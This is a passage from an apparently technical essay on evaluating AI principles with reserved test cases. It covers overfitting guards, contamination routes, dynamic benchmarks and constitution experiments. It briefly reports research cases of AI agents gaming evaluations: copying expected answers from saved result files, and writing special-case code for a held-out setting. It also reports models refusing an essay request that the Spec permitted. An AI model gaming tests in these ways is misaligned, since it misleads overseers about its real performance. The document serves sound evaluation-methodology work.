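These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true success rate. If the rate is known to be near 80%, a bell-curve approximation lowers the three main figures to about 500, 1,050 and 5,000. The argument also makes several assumptions:

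- The cases are independent draws from one population, which stays the same for all ten rounds. If they come in families of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the team needs three times as many, or about 6,400 for pass-or-fail answers.
- Each new version depends only on the original text, the official answers, and things unrelated to the reserved cases. Hubis and colleagues assume, for instance, that the people who label the cases never talk to the developers outside the system. If a judge mentions over lunch that the rule did badly on medical cases, the count of paths is no longer valid.
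- The team fixes the pass mark and the maximum number of rounds in advance, and counts every test, including one that somebody ran just to check the script.
- The verdicts are right. Otherwise the figures apply only to agreement with the judges.

Few developers could settle 2,100 verdicts, but they may not need that many. Renggli and colleagues note that a team can estimate how much better a new version is than an old one by labeling only the cases on which the two differ. Suppose each revision changes the answer on at most 16% of cases, the share on which the audience patch and the old confidentiality rule gave different answers. By their formula, ten pass-or-fail rounds would then take about 1,600 cases, but any one round would need verdicts on only about 255 of them. This suits principles well, since reaching a verdict takes far more work than producing a case. But the team learns only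 which version is better, not how good either one is. The judges also have to decide after the new text is written, so someone must keep them from seeing it.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called *Thresholdout* that lets authors see more than a pass or fail while limiting what they learn about the reserved cases. The authors can do anything they like with the revision set but can test on the reserved set only through the algorithm. For each version they submit, it goes through these steps:

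1. It scores the version on the revision set and on the reserved set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, say 4 points, that includes some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it reports the revision-set score. The authors learn only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the reserved-set score with some noise added. It then subtracts one from a budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
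5. Once the budget is spent, it stops answering.

Suppose a text full of exceptions scores 100% on the revision set and 60% on the reserved set. The authors might see 61% and lose one unit of their budget. If a text scored 84% on the revision set and 82% on the reserved set, they would probably see 84% and lose nothing.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. It ensures that changing a single record barely changes the probability of any given output. If no single reserved case noticeably affects the answers, the authors cannot fit their text to it, even by accident.

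Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on artificial data. They generated a training set, which corresponds to the revision set, and a reserved set, each with 10,000 data points. Each point had 10,000 random attributes and a random label of plus or minus one, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data, and combined their votes to predict the label. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but only about 50% accurate on fresh data. This is the same mistake as in the example of the ten useless clauses, on a larger scale.

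When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a threshold of 4 points, the false accuracy disappeared. The reported figures could still be off by up to 4 points, since the algorithm ignores smaller gaps. In another run, 20 of the attributes actually were weakly connected to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the algorithm had prevented overfitting without hiding everything useful.

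The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. For ten versions, an error of 5 points and a budget of one, the published theorem requires about four million cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for direct use, but a team with 300 cases can treat Thresholdout only as a rule of thumb. With 300 cases in each set, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.3 points from chance alone, so the threshold would have to be around 7 points to avoid frequent false alarms. A threshold that high would catch a long list of exceptions but miss modest overfitting.

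Thresholdout uses little of its budget when versions rarely overfit, but authors who revise a text until it handles every known hard case will usually score close to 100% on the revision set. The gap between that score and the held-out score would then exceed the threshold nearly every time and quickly use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues remark that the guarantee doesn't depend on where the comparison score comes from, so a team could instead use the score on a separate selection set, which should be closer to the true score.

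### The Ladder and the length of a rule

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old best again. An author who tries a useless clause will therefore usually learn only that it made no clear improvement. The number of clear improvements is also limited, because each one raises the score by at least the margin and the score can't exceed 100%.

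Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard of 4,000 cases by submitting random guesses and combining those that did better than average. The leaderboard's scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed at about the level expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, and the Ladder ranked them almost exactly as the ordinary leaderboard had.

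The proven guarantee is nearly worthless for a few hundred moral cases. With ten rounds on 300 cases, it allows an error of about 45 percentage points even with the best choice of margin. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of a rule disagree on 16% of 300 cases, the margin is about 2.3 points. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, but it takes no extra effort and would have filtered out many of the useless clauses.

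A stricter variant, from Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), gives a more useful guarantee. It reports only whether the new version beat the best so far. By their bound, a team that makes ten attempts on 300 cases and stops after at most three improvements can trust the winning score to within about 12 points. That margin is wide, but even a single test on 300 cases only guarantees a score to within 8 points by the same kind of calculation. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Five rule authors who query separately and compare notes would therefore need five times as many cases as a team with one shared record.

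All these results follow from a principle that Dwork and colleagues state in general form. If k bits are enough to record everything the authors learned from the reserved set, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a version fixed in advance. Ten pass-or-fail answers take ten bits to record, so for them the factor is at most 1,024.

Arora and Zhang measure the finished model. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created. The referee knows everything discovered before then and nothing discovered since. The *description length* of a model is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce it, and a short description leaves little room for information about the test cases. For ResNet-152, an image classifier with an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 test images, they needed 1,032 bits, counting English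 at ten bits a word. They concluded that its true error rate was at most 9.49%, whatever its designers had learned from the test images.

The same approach applies to rules, which are already in English. The audience patch has 31 words, or 310 bits. With 300 cases, the guarantee would be a meaningless 60 points, and a 5-point guarantee would take about 44,000 cases. With 300 cases and a tolerance of 15 points, a patch could be only about 14 bits long, which is less than two words.

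Only wording that could have come from the reserved cases has to be counted. A rule written before the set existed adds no bits. If rule authors write 16 alternative clauses before the first test and then use the results to choose one, the choice adds four bits, however long the clauses are. Rule authors should therefore write out their options before testing instead of composing new wording in response to each result.

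Some evidence suggests that ordinary development stays well within these limits. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, using a validation set for feedback. After each improvement, another model compressed the agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent without access to the validation set then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt, and matched the original in 38 of 41 cases. One-bit feedback also worked at least as well as full scores on all eight datasets. Apparently the useful strategies were simple, and the agents needed little information from the validation set to find them. Studies of heavily reused test sets have also generally found less overfitting than the worst case allows. But the validation sets in this experiment held at least 5,000 examples each, and the agents couldn't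 read them. A team that has only 300 test cases and reads its failures runs a much greater risk of overfitting.

### Routes of contamination

These guarantees cover only what authors learn from official answers. Information about reserved cases can also reach the principles or the tested model in other ways.

| Route | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The reserved score keeps rising, but the score on newly written cases does not | Release only pass or fail, and limit the rounds in advance |
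| Inspected failures | The text improves on the cases that authors read and not on the others | Move the whole case family to the revision set |
| Authors' memory | Access logs show that an author once wrote, judged or discussed a reserved case | Replace the family, or keep that author out of the revision |
| Paraphrased cases in the rule text | An example in the text has the same facts and conflict as a reserved case | Compare the text with the set before every test, and drop the example or the family |
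| An AI drafter that has seen the cases | A fresh drafter cannot match the score when given only the idea behind the revision | Run the drafter in a workspace without the cases, results or old transcripts |
| Publication followed by training | The model does better on published cases than on equally hard new ones, or can complete their wording | Keep a private set, and stop using published cases for later models |

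Inspecting failures is the most tempting route, since authors can hardly repair a rule without knowing what went wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from a related task. Developers tuned a judge model's instructions on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80% of the projects. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 projects not used for tuning.

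Memory is harder to monitor, because no statistical test reliably detects the influence of a case that an author once saw. The access log of the sealed set is usually the best evidence available, though it is incomplete.

Paraphrase matters because principle sets often contain worked examples. Suppose someone who has heard about the heart-condition case adds an example about an asthmatic user and a climbing school. The example reveals how to answer the reserved case, but a search for copied text would miss it because the two share hardly any words. The check therefore has to compare situations. A judge model can do this, as long as nobody passes its findings to the drafters.

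Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, observed a similar leak in programming. Three AI models wrote fast programs for graphics chips and received feedback on some task settings, while Gallego held back another setting for a final test. By mistake, three of the task descriptions mentioned the held-out setting. Nobody had asked the models to game the test, but four of the winning programs contained special code for that setting and passed the final test with large speed gains. When Gallego removed the mentions and ran the search again, all four special cases disappeared. Similarly, an AI drafter whose instructions mention a reserved situation may well write a clause for it.

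AI drafters can also find the cases themselves. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with file access found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, against 68.1% in a clean workspace. A drafter that sees only the cases it is allowed to see may still overfit to them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA, an automatic optimizer, made strong gains on its original tasks but transferred weakly or negatively to new ones.

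The fresh-drafter check in the table comes from Bertran and colleagues. They gave their agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and all but 6 of the other 64. For principles, a team could have a new drafter write a text from the revision set and a two-sentence summary of the revision, then compare that text with the original revision on the reserved cases. This requires another test and assumes that the new drafter did not see the cases in training.

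Publishing the cases can compromise the test for every model whose training data might include them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a test set permanently private, adding new examples regularly, and publishing training cutoff dates. When the test evaluates the text of the principles, the judge model is an additional risk, because it may recall the published verdict instead of applying the rule. A simple check is to have it judge the cases without the principles. If it still matches nearly all the verdicts, the cases are either easy or already in its training data, and either way its score is weak evidence about the text.

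### When to retire a set

Renggli and colleagues build a retirement rule into their system. A "new testset alarm" counts the tests and signals that a new set is needed when the planned number is used up. If the team chose the scheme that needs fewer test examples because it stops at the first pass, the alarm also goes off when a version passes. The limit has to come from the original calculation, so a team that planned for ten rounds cannot add an eleventh just because the tenth was nearly good enough.

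The team should also retire the whole set early if somebody publishes it, loses track of who has a copy, or lets an AI drafter read the folder, because it can't tell which cases influenced the text. It should do the same when the situations the assistant faces change. For instance, confidentiality cases written before an assistant could remember earlier conversations would be a poor sample of the ones it faces afterwards.

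If authors read only the cases their patch failed, retiring just those families inflates the patch's score on the rest. Suppose the audience patch gets 82 of 100 cases right and its authors read the 18 failures. If the team removes only those 18, the same patch will score 100% on the remaining 82. The team should choose at random, before the test, which families to open afterwards, covering perhaps 30 of the 100 cases. The authors can then study every failure among those 30, and the other 70 remain a fair sample. If the team releases any result on those 70, it still has to count the test against the limit for those cases.

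Retired cases keep much of their value. Hubis and colleagues give each retired test set to the developers to use in working on the next version. For principles, the old reserved set becomes a new revision set with its verdicts already settled, and the principles' writers can now read what they got wrong.

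## Theory and simulation: drawing fresh cases after each revision

Once the team has given a retired set to the authors, it needs new cases to test the next version. If it draws them only after that version is final, the authors cannot have fitted the text to them, so adaptive reuse cannot happen. The ordinary interval for a single test therefore applies to each batch, even if the authors have read every earlier case and studied every failure.

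Fresh cases also allow more detailed feedback. A developer whose principles rest on five values may want a separate score for each. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes fixed test sets used to score submissions on many criteria, which developers can weight however they like. With enough criteria, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, even if developers learn only which submission is roughly the best so far. Mechanisms like the Ladder offer less protection, since a version can be "best" in many ways. It is unclear how often this problem arises in ordinary development, but a team that draws a new batch after each revision can ignore it and show the principles' authors everything.

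The main cost of drawing fresh cases is getting a new set of verdicts for every round. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of one written and checked example at $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary language datasets, and at about $1.00 for a dataset whose writers had to fool a model. A panel that has to argue over a hard case will cost far more. Over ten rounds, drawing fresh cases also takes several times as many cases as reusing one large set and giving only pass-or-fail answers.

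### One round of redrawing

1. The authors freeze the new text, and someone outside the team stores a dated copy.
2. The tester draws a batch from a source that the team has described in writing, such as a random sample of one month's user complaints.
3. Judges settle the verdicts without seeing either version of the principles or the answers that either version gives.
4. The tester scores the old and new versions on the same batch, with the same reader or judge model applying both.
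5. The team records the result and releases the whole batch, with its verdicts, to the authors for the next revision.

Blinding matters more here than with a reserved set, because the judges decide the cases after the revision and could easily have heard what the new text prescribes.

The written description of the source keeps the tester from picking cases that happen to suit the new text. It also determines what the score measures. If users keep complaining about the same things, a fresh batch will include cases similar to ones the authors have already read. Those cases should count toward an estimate of how the text handles complaints, but they show little about how it handles new situations, so the tester should report them separately.

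Under this procedure, every adopted version gets two scores, first as the challenger and then, one round later, as the old version. Selection bias slightly inflates only the first score. With fresh cases, a useless revision can still pass by luck. If each such revision has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

### Anchor cases

Suppose the audience patch scores 82% on the first batch. Its writers read the 18 failures and write a second edition, which scores 78% on the next batch. To compare the editions on the same cases, the tester also runs the original patch on the second batch, where it scores 71%. The second edition is seven points ahead, but with 100 cases that is weak evidence of improvement.

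Scores from different batches are not comparable by themselves. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that equal scores on different questions can represent different levels of ability, and that this problem affects the first and second versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for language models. Educational testers solve it by having some of the same people take both tests or by putting some of the same questions in both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the first method, with language models as the common test-takers. Rerunning the old principles on the new batch applies the same idea, and it works well because testing the principles doesn't change their text.

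The old version may be unavailable, either because paying human readers to apply every earlier text again is too expensive or because the developer has withdrawn the model trained on that version. The tester can then use *anchor cases*, a few cases with settled verdicts that appear in every batch and that the authors never see.

Suppose version A scores 80% on the first batch and 70% on the anchors, while version B scores 80% on the second batch and 80% on the anchors. B did better on the cases they shared but no better on the rest, so the second batch was probably harder. The *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing, turns this into a number. It gives the probability of a right answer as

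1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and β the difficulty of the question. The log-odds of a right answer are then simply θ − β. A score of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85 and a score of 80% to 1.39, so B is 0.54 better than A. On the first batch, B should therefore have log-odds of 1.39 + 0.54 = 1.93, which is a score of about 87%. (This treats all the cases in a batch as equally hard.)

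With 20 anchors, however, the difference between 70% and 80% is only two cases. If the two versions disagree on 16% of the anchors, a team would need about 120 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, by Miller's formula. With a few anchors, a team can therefore detect only a large change in difficulty.

Anchors work best if testers know their difficulty in advance. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, had nine reference models answer each candidate item 40 times. They kept an item only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, since an item that every model always passes or always fails gives little help in placing a new model on the scale. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, also hold the known difficulties fixed while adding new datasets. Checking that an old and a new test measure the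 same thing is harder. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant relationship between two tests would require roughly 23 to 31 systems that had taken both, and few teams will have that many versions of their principles.

Leaked anchors do more harm than having no anchors. If the authors learn what the anchors are, the next version will do well on them, the fresh batch will look harder than it is, and the team will adjust the score upwards. The tester should therefore keep the anchor results secret as well as the cases.

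A few anchors can also help check the judges. Suppose the panel decides the 20 anchors again in each round, mixed in with the new cases. If it reverses five of its earlier verdicts, its standards have probably shifted, and a lower score may be due entirely to that shift rather than to the principles or the batch.

### Shirali, Abebe and Hardt on dynamic benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers began drawing new cases repeatedly largely to improve models. On Dynabench, a web platform introduced by Kiela and colleagues, people tried to write examples that the current model got wrong but other people got right. Developers could train a stronger model on these examples, and that model became the target in the next round of this *dynamic benchmark*. Kiela and colleagues already worried about "cyclical" progress, in which each new model forgets what earlier ones had learned.

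Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, turned the process into a mathematical model with three repeating steps:

1. Model builders fit a classifier to the current data, with an error rate of at most ε.
2. Annotators collect the classifier's failures, spread evenly over everything it gets wrong.
3. The organizer mixes the starting data and the failures from every round so far in equal parts, and the builders fit the next classifier to the mixture.

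The final answer on each case is the majority vote of all the classifiers. Suppose ε is 5% and the starting data are typical of the cases that matter. The first classifier is wrong on at most 5% of cases. Half of the second classifier's data are failures of the first. The second is wrong on at most 5% of its data, and so on at most 10% of those failures. Both are therefore wrong on at most 0.5% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third and first classifiers are both wrong on at most 0.75% of cases, and the third and second on at most 1.5%. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2.75%, or 11ε².

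Progress can stall after three rounds. For any number of rounds, Shirali and colleagues construct a situation in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases. When ε is 5%, that is only 0.03% of cases, so later rounds may still help. But no number of rounds guarantees an error of a smaller order than ε². In these situations, every classifier fails on the same small core of cases, plus a larger group that changes each round. The core makes up at most 2.5% of any classifier's failures, so the next classifier can get all of it wrong and still meet its 5% target.

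A hierarchical design does better. The organizer runs three rounds, takes the vote, collects the cases the vote gets wrong, and mixes them into the data for another block of three rounds. A third block follows, and the final answer is the majority of the three votes. This takes nine rounds of annotation and guarantees an error of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues prove that the design cannot guarantee ε⁴, which is what it would achieve if the second layer squared the error again, as the first does.

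They also simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the examples that an initial classifier got right, so a perfect solution existed. In 100 runs on photographs and 50 on sentences, the average error of the vote leveled off above zero. The error after the first few rounds poorly predicted how a run would end. A better predictor was how often the vote failed on cases that two early classifiers had also failed on. The classifiers were tiny even for 2022, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, so the simulations are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number of rounds.

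### From classifiers to written principles

A fresh batch of cases can measure the principles accurately even if their improvement has stalled, but the batch has to come from the whole source. A dynamic benchmark collects failures on purpose, so the score on those cases is a poor measure of how often the text fails overall.

The guarantee for three rounds depends on the vote, but developers normally publish one set of principles, not three that decide by vote. Without the vote, the guarantee is much weaker, even for a reviser who never makes a mistake on any kind of case collected so far. At most 20 of that reviser's versions can be wrong on more than 5% of cases, but the latest version may be one of them.

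Shirali and colleagues make two other assumptions that are too generous for principles. They work with whole distributions of data instead of finite samples, which leaves out overfitting, the main danger when authors study a hundred cases. They also assume that annotators sample evenly from all failures, but real testers find the failures they think to look for. On the other hand, authors who edit one clause usually leave the others alone, so revising a text probably breaks fewer previously correct cases than training a new classifier does.

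The least plausible assumption for hard cases is that a perfect answer exists. Suppose the verdict on a tenth of all cases is effectively random because reasonable judges disagree. Any set of principles will mismatch the verdict on about half of those, or 5% of all cases. If it is also wrong on 5% of the clear cases, these add another 4.5%, so just over half of the collected failures are noise. Once revisions have reduced the error on clear cases to 1%, noise makes up 85% of the failures. Shirali and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which randomly labeled cases come to make up a substantial share of the data. A team that revises its principles on failures alone would end up writing rules to fit random verdicts. Allowing "either" as a verdict removes many of these cases before they reach the team.

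To counter forgetting, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on the examples from all earlier rounds, perhaps with less weight on older ones, just as programmers keep their old software tests. Authors can reuse released batches in the same way to test revised principles. They should look especially for case families that fail in version after version, since these may form the kind of small core that never gets fixed.

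### A 20-round experiment

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tried a long version of the process with real people. Crowd workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not. Wallace and colleagues ran three collection methods side by side for 20 rounds, with 550 examples per method in each round:

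- In the first, workers wrote their sentences without seeing any model.
- In the second, they earned a bonus for fooling a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the third, they earned it for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Other workers labeled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept an example if the first three workers agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more had labeled it. This left about 7,000 of the 11,000 examples per method. To compare the methods, the researchers trained models on each collection and tested them on roughly 1,000 sentences that experts had written separately, with no model to fool. They therefore used a fixed reserved set to measure progress, even though the experiment was about redrawing cases.

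Over the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate models. By round 20, the examples aimed at the retrained model produced the most accurate one, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples. Humans scored 93.2%. Each example written to fool a model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. On two outside test sets, all three methods did about equally well, so the extra effort had improved the models' handling of these ten paragraphs but not their ability at the task in general.

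The late gains do not contradict the theory of a stall after three rounds, because Shirali and colleagues describe only what is guaranteed in the worst case. Each of their rounds also reveals the full range of a model's failures, whereas 550 sentences reveal only a few. The early result may be more relevant to rule authors. A team that can collect only three or four small batches should probably start with ordinary cases and look for hard ones later.

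Both studies used models that are now very old. More recent work uses language models to write the cases, or finds cases by looking for disagreements among the models.

### Hundreds of thousands of cases from pairs of values

The stress test by Zhang and colleagues shows how to generate cases on a large scale. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models turned the pairs into user requests. Because the first drafts were often too neutral to be difficult, the models also wrote two variants of each request, with the user leaning towards a different value in each. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, Zhang and colleagues had over 410,000 scenarios, which they reduced to about 300,000 by dropping near duplicates.

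A team could use this recipe as its stated source in step 2 of the redrawing procedure. The list yields almost 5.5 million pairs, which leaves plenty for later rounds. But judges would still have to decide the verdicts, and the models that write the cases may share blind spots with the models under test.

Since nobody can judge 300,000 cases, Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between the twelve models they tested to choose which ones to focus on. For each case, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' 0-to-6 scores on each of the two values and used the larger result as the disagreement score. The threshold was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and six score 3. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and the divergence was strong in more than 70,000.

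They then tested whether disagreement points to problems in the principles. Five OpenAI models answered 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 on which the five disagreed strongly. Three judge models compared the answers with OpenAI's Model Spec, and an answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result | Random scenarios | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five models fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
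| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Scenarios in which all five fail are the most useful to rule authors, because they often involve contradictory principles. About one in 90 random scenarios is of this kind, compared with one in 20 after filtering.

### Why the filter cannot give an error rate

The filtered figures describe only the scenarios that passed the filter. Some model breaks the Spec on 82.1% of those scenarios, compared with 23.9% of random ones, so a developer who applied the filtered figure to value conflicts in general would overestimate the rate more than threefold.

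Filtering for disagreement also hides failures that all the models share. In one scenario, a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, although under the Spec they should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation. That verdict is debatable because the Spec also calls for factual accuracy, but a filter for disagreement would have excluded the case. It would also miss a clear but bad rule, because every model would apply it in the same way.

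The solution is to sample both the cases the filter selects and the cases it rejects, then weight each group's results by its share of all cases. Suppose a team generates 10,000 confidentiality cases and the models disagree on 1,000 of them. Judges settle verdicts on 100 cases from each group, and the principles are wrong on 40 of the disputed cases and 5 of the undisputed ones. The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%, and more than half of the errors are in cases where the models agree. The estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, the same as for 200 cases drawn at random, but the team gets 45 failures to study instead of the 17 or so that a random sample would contain.

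Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use this kind of weighting for content moderation. They write long rule texts that define categories such as harassment, have several models apply them to real conversations, and trace each disagreement to an unclear passage. They then revise the text and have the models apply it to the same conversations again to confirm that the revision worked. For the final evaluation, they use two datasets that were not used in the revisions. From each they take 200 conversations per category that an automatic system flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it did not, then weight the results to reflect how rare harmful content is.

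On one of these datasets, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, models using the detailed texts disagreed with each other up to 57 times less than models using one-paragraph definitions. This shows that the texts are clearer, but models can agree on a wrong answer. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that disagreement alone may miss rare edge cases.

Even a properly weighted failure rate applies only to the source of the cases. Zhang and colleagues' random scenarios all force a conflict between values, which most conversations do not. Zhang and colleagues note that the values come from Claude's conversations and so overrepresent those Claude tends to express. The models that wrote the scenarios also refused many dangerous topics, which left too few cases on biological and chemical risks. The 23.9% is therefore a failure rate only for scenarios generated this way. To learn how often its principles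 fail in actual use, a developer has to draw at least some of the fresh cases from that use.

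## Experiments: revised rule texts scored on unseen cases

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a revision by changing only the rule text and scoring the same model with the old and new versions on cases that nobody consulted while writing either. Few researchers have published such a comparison for ethical rules, and the most detailed one takes its hard cases from science fiction.

### Rules from 824 stories

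Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, had a language model list films, television series, novels and science books in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each of the 824 works, the model went through three steps from memory, without access to the work itself:

1. It listed the moments at which a robot or AI has to decide something.
2. It described each moment in the first person, leaving out the characters' names, and wrote several actions that the robot could take. One was the action from the story, and the others included both good and bad alternatives.
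3. It wrote general rules that would forbid the bad actions and allow the good ones.

The resulting dataset contains 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and 13,426 different rules. One question, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, describes a ship's computer that has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let the other back in. The rules from the same film include "I shall not intentionally deceive or manipulate humans."

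The researchers split the material by work, so that questions about the same computer would fall on the same side of the split. The validation set contained six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *Runaround*, *Superintelligence*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. The other works supplied 13,265 rules, which the researchers combined into constitutions of up to 128 rules. They chose the rules for some constitutions at random and assembled others with a merging program that rejected rules that overlapped with existing ones or seemed unethical.

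Three people rated every answer to the 51 validation questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The researchers dropped 20 answers that the raters flagged as faulty, which left 264. All three raters agreed on 189 of these, and the main results use only those. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, a constitution and used it to classify each answer as violating the constitution or not. The constitution's score is the share of these classifications that matched the raters' judgments.

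Nearly all the constitutions scored around 90%, while the model scored 79.4% without one. This gap overstates the benefit of the constitutions, because without one the model had to decide whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it follows a text. Comparisons between two constitutions don't have this problem, because the model answers the same question about both.

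### One amendment to Asimov's Three Laws

The researchers also had the model revise rules itself. It listed ethical problems with a rule, rewrote the rule to fix them, and repeated this for up to ten passes. It received the rule and the earlier amendments but no test questions, so it could only use hard cases it generated itself.

They applied this to several constitutions written by people, including Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless doing so breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so breaks either of the others. One pass of amendment raised the Three Laws' score from 91.0% to 95.8%, the highest of any constitution in this condition.

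The gain is nine answers, from 172 to 181. Its p-value in a McNemar test depends on how many right answers the amended laws made wrong, which can't be determined from the published totals. If the laws corrected nine answers and made none wrong, p is 0.004. If they corrected 13 and made four wrong, p is just below 0.05, and if they made five or more wrong, it is above 0.05. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but the 189 answers are to at most 51 questions from six works.

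A bigger problem is selection bias, because the researchers compared 182 constitutions on the same answers. The 58 scores they list have a mean of about 91.7% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone could produce most of that spread. The highest of 182 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 95.8%. The winning score is therefore about what the highest-scoring of 182 equally good constitutions would get by chance.

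Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the disputed answers probably made the test easier, and they also report scores that include answers with a two-to-one majority. The amendment raised this score from 85.2% to 88.2%, or from 224 to 232 answers out of 263. The counts imply that the amended laws got 51 of the 74 disputed answers right and the original laws got 52, so all of the improvement was on answers that the raters had agreed on unanimously.

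### When good and bad are inverted

In a second condition, the researchers told the model to invert its understanding of good and bad. Any remaining accuracy should then come from the text rather than the model's own values. In this condition, the same amendment cut the Three Laws' score from 70.9% to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for this loss is much stronger than the evidence for the gain. Under the amended laws, the number of correct answers fell from 134 to 85, a net loss of 49. If the answers are independent, p is below 0.001 however many answers were corrected and spoiled to produce that net loss. The result would probably remain significant after a correction for clustering.

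Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a constitution holds up better under this instruction if it is specific. A model can apply a rule like "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness, but "Do what is best for humanity" depends entirely on one. Amending a constitution can make it less specific. In one published example, the model changes Asimov's flat ban on injuring humans into a duty to minimize harm, so that a robot surgeon can operate. The change makes sense for a robot with good judgment, but it gives a robot with inverted values more to misinterpret. Changes of this kind may have weakened the amended Three Laws.

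The inverted condition is useful to a developer mainly for measuring how much the rule text affects the answers. In the normal condition, the single line "Do what is best for humanity" scored 91.0%, the same as the original Three Laws, which suggests that most of these answers did not depend on the specific rule text.

### The same amendments on a larger test

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test, the ASIMOV Benchmark. It draws on photographs of homes and offices, reports of injuries from American hospitals, and written dilemmas, including the science-fiction questions. People labeled 1,140 of the validation items. The researchers compared 339 constitutions and kept the rules, images and situations used to generate those constitutions separate from the test.

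The two papers together show how the Three Laws fared as amendments accumulated:

| Amendment passes | SciFi, normal | SciFi, inverted | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 70.9% | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 95.8% | 45.0% | 83.0% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 60.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 44.4% | 83.3% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 41.3% | 81.5% | 54.0% |

Each pass builds on the one before, so a real improvement from the first pass should have lasted unless a later pass undid it. By the fifth pass the gain had disappeared. On the larger test, every amended version scored below the original in both conditions, so a developer who looked only at the first two cells of the SciFi column would have adopted a text that scored lower on the larger test.

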